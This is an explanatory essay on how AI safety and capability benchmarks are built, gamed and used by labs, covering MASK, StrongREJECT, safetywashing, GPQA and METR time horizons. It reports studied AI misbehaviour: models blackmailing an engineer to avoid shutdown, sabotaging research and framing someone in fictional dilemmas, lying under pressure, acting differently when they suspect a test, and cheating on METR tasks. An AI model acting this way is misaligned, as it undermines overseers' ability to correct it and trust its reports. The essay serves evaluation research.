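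Progress against one set of attacks may not carry over to another. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that 0.04% of standard jailbreaks succeeded against the model, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, an academic test, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

Some test questions are too dangerous to publish, because a detailed question about making a pathogen could help someone make one. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. The questions come from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so outsiders can't use them to compare xAI's models with anyone else's. Public tests such as WMDP use multiple-choice questions about related knowledge, which makes them safer to share but less direct.

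A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In 9% of xAI's automated audits, Grok 4.20 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI cautions that a model could recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a version of the company's auditing tool, Petri, that addresses this problem with more realistic scenarios. xAI built its audit on Petri, so a safety tool can spread between rival labs without a leaderboard.

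### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model never fails in 500 test conversations. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^500

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.6%. In a million conversations, that would mean about 6,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure per million, a tester would need about three million conversations in a row without a failure.

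Good models are hard to rank on safety because they rarely fail. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of getting through a 500-conversation test without a failure, and a model that is ten times safer has a 99.5% chance, so both would usually get perfect scores.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Testers often choose difficult cases, which exposes more faults but makes it harder to estimate how often faults occur in real use. Companies also don't always give readers enough information to do the calculation. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.00% of requests in its child-safety tests, but doesn't give the number of requests alongside that result.

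Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, typically with no margin of error. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the boundaries between severity levels.

They propose multiplying the share of each type of harmful request that a model answers by how common that type is. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of a large sample of real conversations. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. By their formula, the model would answer about 11 self-harm requests and about 9,000 requests for sexual content per million queries. (Their published table gives 1,200 for sexual content and 11,500 for violence, which doesn't match the formula.) These numbers leave out severity, and one answer that encourages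 self-harm could be worse than thousands of explicit stories.

### Safety scores and capability

In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety tested dozens of models to see whether safety benchmarks measured anything that capability benchmarks didn't (Ren, Basart and colleagues, *Safetywashing*). If not, a lab could build a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is called safetywashing.

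They first gave each model a single capability score, using 12 benchmarks that included MMLU, MATH and GSM8K. They rescaled the results on each benchmark so that the average model got 0 and a model one standard deviation above average got 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

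Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The scores ranged from −7.56 or lower, for a tiny version of Qwen, to at least 4.85, for a large Mixtral model. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmark results.

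Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, putting safer models higher, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

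| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral wrongs | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Writing replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
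| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from a stereotype | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, for example, but were more sycophantic. The scoring rule could matter more than the subject. Researchers can measure calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, or with a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error.

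Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should focus on problems that won't go away as models improve. They also asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and to design tests where that correlation is low.

### Objections and later tests

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, and TruthfulQA should record that improvement. But the correlation suggests that labs would have made much of this progress anyway. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

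The estimate of about half depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. The study counted Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and GPQA, which labs now use as a science test. Leaving out such tests would lower the share of benchmarks whose scores follow capability.

The sample of models was also small. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true value from about −10% to 60%. Many of the models came from the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. This uncertainty hardly affects the result for TruthfulQA, but it makes the 40% cutoff rather arbitrary.

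A correlation also doesn't show how much a score rises. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' online summary of the study, a reader pointed out that nobody could advertise a big advance on a benchmark where all models score nearly the same. The paper mentions the slope of the relationship, but its methods section doesn't explain it.

The authors expected the correlations to change. TruthfulQA scores had correlated less with capability among weaker models, and the authors thought sycophancy scores might follow the same pattern.

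Later studies mostly support the claim that greater capability doesn't automatically make models safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their LMArena ratings.

Wang and colleagues compared a capability score based on MMLU and GPQA with how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models, but weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

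Their work also shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm seemed to trade off against recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

One of their results is more encouraging for safety benchmarks. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts, even after adjusting for capability. The correlation was 0.72, though with only 19 models the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that either measures safety in general.

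### TruthfulQA and BBQ

Researchers at Oxford and OpenAI released TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. At first, larger models did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Scaling up therefore seemed likely to make the problem worse, but the trend later reversed.

Labs adopted TruthfulQA, and some treated its results as evidence of honesty. But a model can give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one, so a higher score may only show that it knows more. TruthfulQA probably drew attention to models' false answers, but labs could improve their scores just by making more capable models. xAI's 2026 model cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 don't list it among their tests.

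BBQ, the social-bias test from New York University, pairs each ambiguous question with a clear version. An ambiguous question might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them struggled with a phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds the missing information, and the model has to use it even if it contradicts a stereotype.

Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety, although the test's makers meant them only as a check on the ambiguous ones. More capable models tend to do better on the clear questions. The makers had explained how to use the test, but they couldn't stop a lab from promoting results on the half that made its models look better.

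BBQ has stayed in use longer than most benchmarks, and Anthropic was still running it in September 2026. Samuel Bowman, one of BBQ's makers, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote some of the company's research on safety training. Researchers who write safety tests can therefore influence a lab by joining it, whether or not their tests become popular.

### StrongREJECT and MASK

StrongREJECT, released in 2024 by a group based mainly at Berkeley, corrected a fault in earlier tests of how models respond to harmful requests. Some jailbreaks got a model to agree to help but produced vague or useless answers, and the earlier tests counted these as successes. StrongREJECT also rates how useful the answer is. OpenAI used it in the system card for o1, and xAI used it for Grok 4.6. Its wide use gives outsiders a common set of questions, but the scores may not be comparable because testers choose which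 jailbreaks to combine with the questions.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released MASK in March 2025 to measure honesty separately from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%. The tester first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for someone who would prefer a lower figure, and then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the model's neutral answers agree with one another but contradict what it wrote under pressure, it has lied. If it gives the same wrong figure throughout, it is inaccurate but honest.

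The benchmark has 1,000 public examples and a held-out set of 500. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* acknowledges that other versions of the honesty measure give weaker, though still negative, correlations. The main score also doesn't count evasive replies as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

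MASK has had one of the clearest effects of any safety benchmark on a lab's written rules. xAI made it a condition of release that a model lies in fewer than half of MASK's cases. This was a low bar, since eight of the ten models in MASK's first published table would have passed. One critic wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Hendrycks, who helped make MASK, has also advised xAI on safety, which may be part of the reason the company adopted it.

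xAI's reported rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, which xAI thinks may be due to better instruction-following. It then changed the scoring. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. On this version, the rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6.

The change is defensible, because people disagree about whether an actor reading a script is lying. But readers can't tell from these figures how much more honest the models became between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. Anthropic also uses MASK, so results reported under that name are now not all comparable.

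### AILuminate and the SafeBench prize

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers best known for testing computer hardware, tried to create an industry standard for AI safety testing. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presented a trial version, and the full benchmark, AILuminate, followed in December 2024. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, and half of its prompts are secret. It gives each system one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", and no system got the top grade at launch.

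AILuminate had much of what an attractive safety benchmark seems to need, including common rules, hidden questions, a simple result and an organisation to run it. Yet no developer in Baack and colleagues' sample advertised an AILuminate grade in a 2025 release announcement, and xAI's cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 don't report one either. Companies may use the benchmark privately or in sales to businesses, but labs haven't started publicly competing for good grades.

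The Center for AI Safety tried to attract more researchers to the problem with SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. It announced eight winners in April 2025. At least four of them have since appeared in xAI's safety documents: Cybench and CVE-Bench, which test hacking skills; BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures; and AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. Attackers succeeded in 33% of the AgentDojo trials against Grok 4.20.

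Labs clearly find these tests useful, but the prize may not be the reason. Cybench and AgentDojo both came out in 2024, before the judges chose the winners, so the competition may have recognised tests that were already successful. Three of the four tests measure what a model can do, which is easier to score than whether it would do harm.

### Missing tests or missing motives?

Labs still left safety benchmarks out of their announcements in 2025, even though many new ones were available, so a lack of benchmarks probably wasn't the main reason they neglected safety. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023, with another 15 datasets appearing in the first two months of 2024.

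xAI's history also points to motives. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported. MASK had been public for four months by then, and StrongREJECT for more than a year. xAI later published a MASK result for the same model, so the missing information wasn't due to a missing test.

By August 2026 xAI was publishing a good deal about safety, but according to xAI, the Grok 4.6 card is mainly meant to show what the model is good at. The card has many charts comparing the model with rivals on coding and office work. On jailbreaks, refusals, self-harm and honesty, it compares Grok 4.6 only with Grok 4.5. xAI could have included rivals there too, since anyone can run the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT on a rival's model. The most likely reason it didn't is that customers choose a model for its coding more often than for its StrongREJECT score.

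Labs do have commercial reasons to care about some kinds of safety. A company won't want an agent that hands over its files after reading a malicious email, which may help explain why tests of prompt injection are popular. Laws can also create a motive. xAI's framework cites a California law that requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks.

The explanation that benchmarks are missing is stronger for less familiar dangers. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 use prepared prompts or triggers to test for known problems. Only 33 search for new forms of a known risk, and two look for unanticipated risks. A lab that wanted to compare its model with a rival's on rare, deliberate deception would struggle to find a convincing public test.

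Existing tests can also stop working. Branford and Kraft note that RealToxicityPrompts, a popular toxicity benchmark, depends on Perspective API, an outside scoring service that is due to close.

So commercial motives seem to better explain why labs neglected familiar problems such as bias and harmful requests, since they could have reported results on usable tests years ago. For deception and other failures that are rare or hard to provoke, the lack of good tests is itself a serious obstacle. A popular leaderboard might give labs more reason to compete on safety, but they could then train for the test.

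### When training fixes only the test

Anthropic trained a model for a safety test and checked whether the model also became safer elsewhere. The test put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an engineer was about to shut the model down, and the model could blackmail him to prevent it. Models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

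They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. This only reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

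The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI itself was never tempted, so the conversations were quite unlike the test. This training matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour on the test rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's principles.

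Anthropic designed both the test and the audits and ran these experiments on small and medium-sized models, so other labs might get different results. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. The test still changed how Anthropic trains its own models, even without a public ranking. It helped the company discover that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools.

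Anthropic gave two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, some training on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same kind of test. A leaderboard of blackmail rates would have shown Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 almost level, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training examples.

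## Capability tests built by safety researchers

Safety researchers have had more success getting labs to advertise capability tests than safety tests. GPQA, MMLU and the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, all came from people concerned about AI's dangers. These researchers built the tests for different reasons, and one had little to do with safety at first.

### GPQA

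David Rein led the work on GPQA at New York University. In The Transcript Desk's edited interview *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, he says he started from the problem of scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

An experiment on oversight needs questions whose answers the researchers know but the supervisor can't check alone. Suppose a non-expert gets 34% of them right and an expert gets 65%. Researchers could let the non-expert consult a model that may be wrong, or watch two models argue for different answers. The method is working if the non-expert's score rises towards 65%, and failing if the models persuade her to choose wrong answers.

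Rein's group asked specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write 448 multiple-choice problems. Other specialists in the same subject and three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely, answered each one. One problem is about telling apart the energies of two short-lived quantum states. A solver has to know that a short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, calculate that uncertainty, and choose the only energy gap larger than it.

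The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised, according to the website LabIndex. The outsiders got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the Diamond subset consists of the 198 questions that the experts checking them answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. The real rule must have been slightly looser, since experts scored only 81.3% on Diamond. The selection suited experiments on oversight, but it also gave labs a hard test with dependable answers and a simple score. In 2025, Western developers highlighted Diamond more than any other benchmark.

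Baack and colleagues find it ironic that labs boast of high GPQA scores. The test's makers looked for questions whose answers people outside the field couldn't check, so a high score suggests that a model has become too capable for people to supervise. Most customers probably take it to mean only that the model is good at science.

It's also unclear how much reasoning the questions require. A question can be hard to answer with a web search because it needs careful thought or because the answer is obscure. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* treats the scores as evidence that models retrieve information better than search engines do. This difference hardly matters for the oversight experiment, because the supervisor can't find the answer in either case, but it matters much more when a lab lists the score under "reasoning".

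GPQA Diamond is now saturated, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's final list, from September 2026, with 95.45% (189 of the 198 questions), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored half a question lower. Of the 138 entries, 65 beat the experts' score of 81.3%. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the highest fair score at around 95%.

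Saturation does less damage to GPQA's original purpose, because Rein wanted to study situations in which a person who knows few of the answers supervises a model that knows nearly all of them.

### MMLU and Dan Hendrycks

MMLU's connection to safety is looser. Hendrycks and his co-authors released it in September 2020, with 15,908 questions, including practice questions, on 57 subjects from law to nutrition. Earlier benchmarks such as GLUE mostly tested linguistic skill, but Hendrycks's group wanted to measure how much models had learned about the world from their training text and whether they could use that knowledge. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

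For about four years, MMLU was the usual way to compare general-purpose models. People had downloaded it more than 100 million times by July 2024. Critics found many errors in it, including wrong answers in the key, but labs kept advertising their scores on it until it was saturated.

Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that helped make Humanity's Last Exam and MASK. He has said the idea for the exam came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. Hendrycks has advised Musk's company xAI on safety since 2023, for a one-dollar salary and no shares. In late 2024 he began advising Scale AI, the exam's other organiser, also for one dollar. He co-founded Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI. Critics argued that the company might profit from a California safety bill that the Center's lobbying arm was sponsoring,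 and in July 2024 he announced that he was giving up his stake.

### METR's time horizon

Beth Barnes left OpenAI, where she worked on alignment, and in 2022 started an evaluation group with the researcher Paul Christiano. The group became METR, an independent non-profit, in December 2023, and Rein now works there. METR wants to predict which abilities could lead to people losing control of AI. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), this work is meant to inform how companies manage risks and how governments track them.

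The time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has at least an 80% chance only on tasks of up to 2 hours. An agent with a long 50% time horizon may therefore be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

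METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. People often mistake the horizon for how long an agent can work by itself. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

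METR's time-horizon test is least reliable for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. As models improved, their scores came to depend on these few tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote, as quoted by Understanding AI.

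Cheating then made the problem worse. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard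 for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR published a new version with longer tasks in November 2026, reporting that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

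METR's update also covers work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What forecasters and labs did with it

Forecasters liked the time horizon because hours of work are easier to extrapolate than a percentage on an exam. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt used it in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* to argue that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps some people had thought possible.

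Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A horizon of one working week in November would be around the top of her range, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

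Labs can include GPQA scores in an announcement whenever they like, but METR runs its own tests, keeps some of the tasks private and needs at least a week or two for each model. OpenAI and Google have instead begun to estimate their models' time horizons, or how long a task the models can handle, in their own staff's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with horizons inferred for the same models from other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

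Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do. Part of the gap is expected, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and automatically checkable, and office work is often neither. His comparison also relies on inferred horizons, which METR didn't measure. But the gap is too wide to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar objection to the original 2025 study, in which no model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. It suggests the chart would have had much less impact if METR had publicised that result.

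### Do capability tests speed up progress?

A hard benchmark may help labs. It gives them a target for improving their models, as OpenAI's Mia Glaese said. Labs can also use it to choose between versions of a model, advertise their scores and, if a program can grade the answers, design similar tasks for training.

Evaluators sometimes encourage higher scores on capability tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) praises PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can train other models, and captions a chart of the results "There's no reason to stop at 51.1%!" The caption refers to the test having no natural maximum, but a higher score would also mean that AI had become better at improving AI.

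*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study Hendrycks co-wrote, advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that won't go away as models improve. Some of his own tests fit that advice poorly, including MMLU, which measures knowledge of college subjects. Models gain that knowledge as they improve, so by the study's standard MMLU was a strange project for a safety researcher. He could reply that measuring a capability is different from improving it, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam justified that test as a common measure for policymakers.

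In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano argued that sharing tasks and results for AI agents reduces risk overall, though he accepted that it might also attract more investment to the field. Barnes said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she doesn't want an arbitrarily large gap between the models that labs have internally and the models that anyone has meaningfully overseen. She also thinks that most people, if they understood the choice, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner.

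Defenders can also argue, with fairly good evidence, that labs would have found other tests anyway. OpenAI wrote HumanEval and SimpleQA. Developers' favourite benchmark of 2025 was a high-school mathematics contest. Musk complained that tests were too easy before Hendrycks's group wrote a harder one. A lab without GPQA could have paid scientists to write something similar, though perhaps a little later.

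If labs would have written their own tests anyway, they might have kept the results private. A public test could therefore do little to speed up progress while still giving outsiders a great deal of information. This defence fits METR's work better than MMLU or GPQA. A government worried about losing control of AI can learn something from even a noisy estimate of the length of tasks that agents complete, but much less from a score in undergraduate law or organic chemistry.

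The warnings have certainly changed forecasts, but it's harder to show that they have changed decisions. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast of AI that can replace the best human researchers, mainly because of a separate METR study. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A new forecast doesn't necessarily change policy, though, and the same results can excite investors as easily as they alarm officials.

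### How to measure the effect

The timing of METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether publishing a capability measure speeds up progress. METR first published the chart in March 2025, and by Greenblatt's figures the doubling time was about 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. But progress in 2024, before the chart existed, was already faster than the longer-run average of 210 days, and labs were also greatly expanding reinforcement learning.

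Comparing progress between subjects would be more informative. Suppose someone publishes a hard physics benchmark, and over the next year models gain 20 points on a secret physics exam and 15 on an equally hard secret geology exam. If models would have gained 15 points a year in physics without the benchmark, the extra 5 points mean it brought progress in physics forward by about four months.

Benchmark makers tend to choose subjects that labs already care about, which would make a benchmark look more influential than it was. A group could correct for this by writing tests in 20 subjects, publishing ten at random, keeping the others secret, and comparing models' progress a year later on fresh questions in all 20. The fresh questions would need an unfamiliar format, since models might otherwise score higher only because they had learned the style of the published tests. The experiment would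 still not detect a general speed-up, such as one caused by investors who see a rising score and put more money into every kind of AI research.

Labs' own records could show how much computing power and staff time a company assigned to raising a score, and what it would have worked on otherwise. METR's study of Anthropic shows that a lab will sometimes let outsiders examine evidence about its pace of research, although Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling parts.

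## Proposals to change the incentives

Researchers have proposed new ways to design benchmarks, maintain them and hold labs to account for the scores they publish. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on frontier labs, so most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations, surveys of existing benchmarks and testing in other fields. Several of the main proposals come from overlapping groups at Stanford.

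### Public designs, private questions

Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark makers keep their questions and answer keys secret, but publish what they are trying to measure, how they built the test and their evidence that the scores are valid. Labs would gain less from memorisation, and outsiders would have more reason to trust the test because they would know how it was made. Makers would also have to defend their methods.

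The SAT, the American college admissions exam, already works this way. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. None of the AI benchmarks that Truong and colleagues examined fully does both. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly all its questions, so developers can train on them. Scale AI's SEAL rankings use secret questions, but outsiders can't check the results. Scale AI also sells training data to developers whose models it ranks.

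Unlike students, who forget most exam questions, a developer can record every question that a tester sends to its model, so makers would have to keep replacing the questions, and someone would have to pay for that. It is also unclear which parts of a test should be secret. Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds, while Kalai and colleagues want tests to state their penalties for wrong answers so that models can respond to them.

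### Tests that keep developers guessing

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop a lab from training for the kinds of task it knows the test contains. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2026, models this problem as a game. An evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society, but she knows only some of those tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how she will choose and score tasks, the developer builds a model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

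If a benchmark maker announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed list with gaps can lead the developer to build something other than the best model for society. They propose that the benchmark maker instead draw one task at random from a private collection. The developer's best strategy is then to maximise its average score over all the tasks it thinks the benchmark maker might draw.

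Suppose coding, medical advice and Swahili translation matter equally, but the evaluator has tests for only the first two. The developer has 100 units of effort, and spending e units on a task earns a score of 10√e. If the evaluator publishes her list of tests, the developer spends 50 units each on coding and medicine. It scores 70.7 on both and 0 on Swahili, an average of 47.1 across the three tasks. If she keeps the list secret and the developer thinks all three tasks are equally likely to be tested, it divides its effort equally and scores 57.7 on each. The model is now more useful, because its average across the three tasks has risen from 47.1 to 57.7, but the published score falls from 70.7 to 57.7 because it covers only coding and medicine.

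The main result limits how much society can lose when the developer's beliefs are wrong:

loss ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the tasks' true importance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each task's importance and the probability the developer gives it.

If the developer in the example correctly guesses that the evaluator has no Swahili test, D is (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3)/2, or 1/3. The actual loss is 10.6 points, but the formula allows a loss of up to 133 points on a 100-point scale. The guarantee is useful only when D is below 1/4, so the developer's beliefs must already be fairly accurate. A developer that doesn't expect anyone to test for deception would have no reason to work on it. The model also assumes that the developer cares only about its expected score and that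 the evaluator acts in society's interest.

If a leaderboard used a single random task, luck would decide much of the ranking. Using more tasks makes the score steadier but reveals more of the collection to the developer. In the model, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks the evaluator has revealed and N is the number that exist. With 400 possible tasks and 20 revealed each week, this fraction reaches one half after 20 weeks. The evaluator can counteract what she reveals by adding what her collection lacks, which she can learn from sources such as users' reports of failures.

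Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation that involved no real developers. It was based on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, of which the evaluator knew 90. Random tests worked better than published ones when the simulated developer knew about many skills and had enough questions to practise on. The losses from leaks grew over time unless the evaluator kept correcting her collection, but they stayed below 0.01. On the same scale, a model's value to society ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55.

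The two proposals are also hard to combine, because publishing a test's design tells developers which abilities to work on. A benchmark maker could publish a long list of abilities and choose at random which ones to test, but labs would have no incentive to work on abilities not on the list. This model, like Cebrian and colleagues' simulation, supports a steady supply of new tests, but HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

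### Weighting questions by what workers want

Most benchmarks give every question equal weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate which weights would do the most good if labs put their effort wherever it raises the score. For a test with a single question, the best weight is

w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the value to society of a better answer, x is how easily a lab can improve it, s is how much the result varies by chance, and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. If two questions are equally valuable and w and r are both 1, a question that is easy to improve and reliable (x = 4, s = 1) has a weight of 0.8, while one that is hard to improve and noisy (x = 1, s = 4) has a weight of 0.2.

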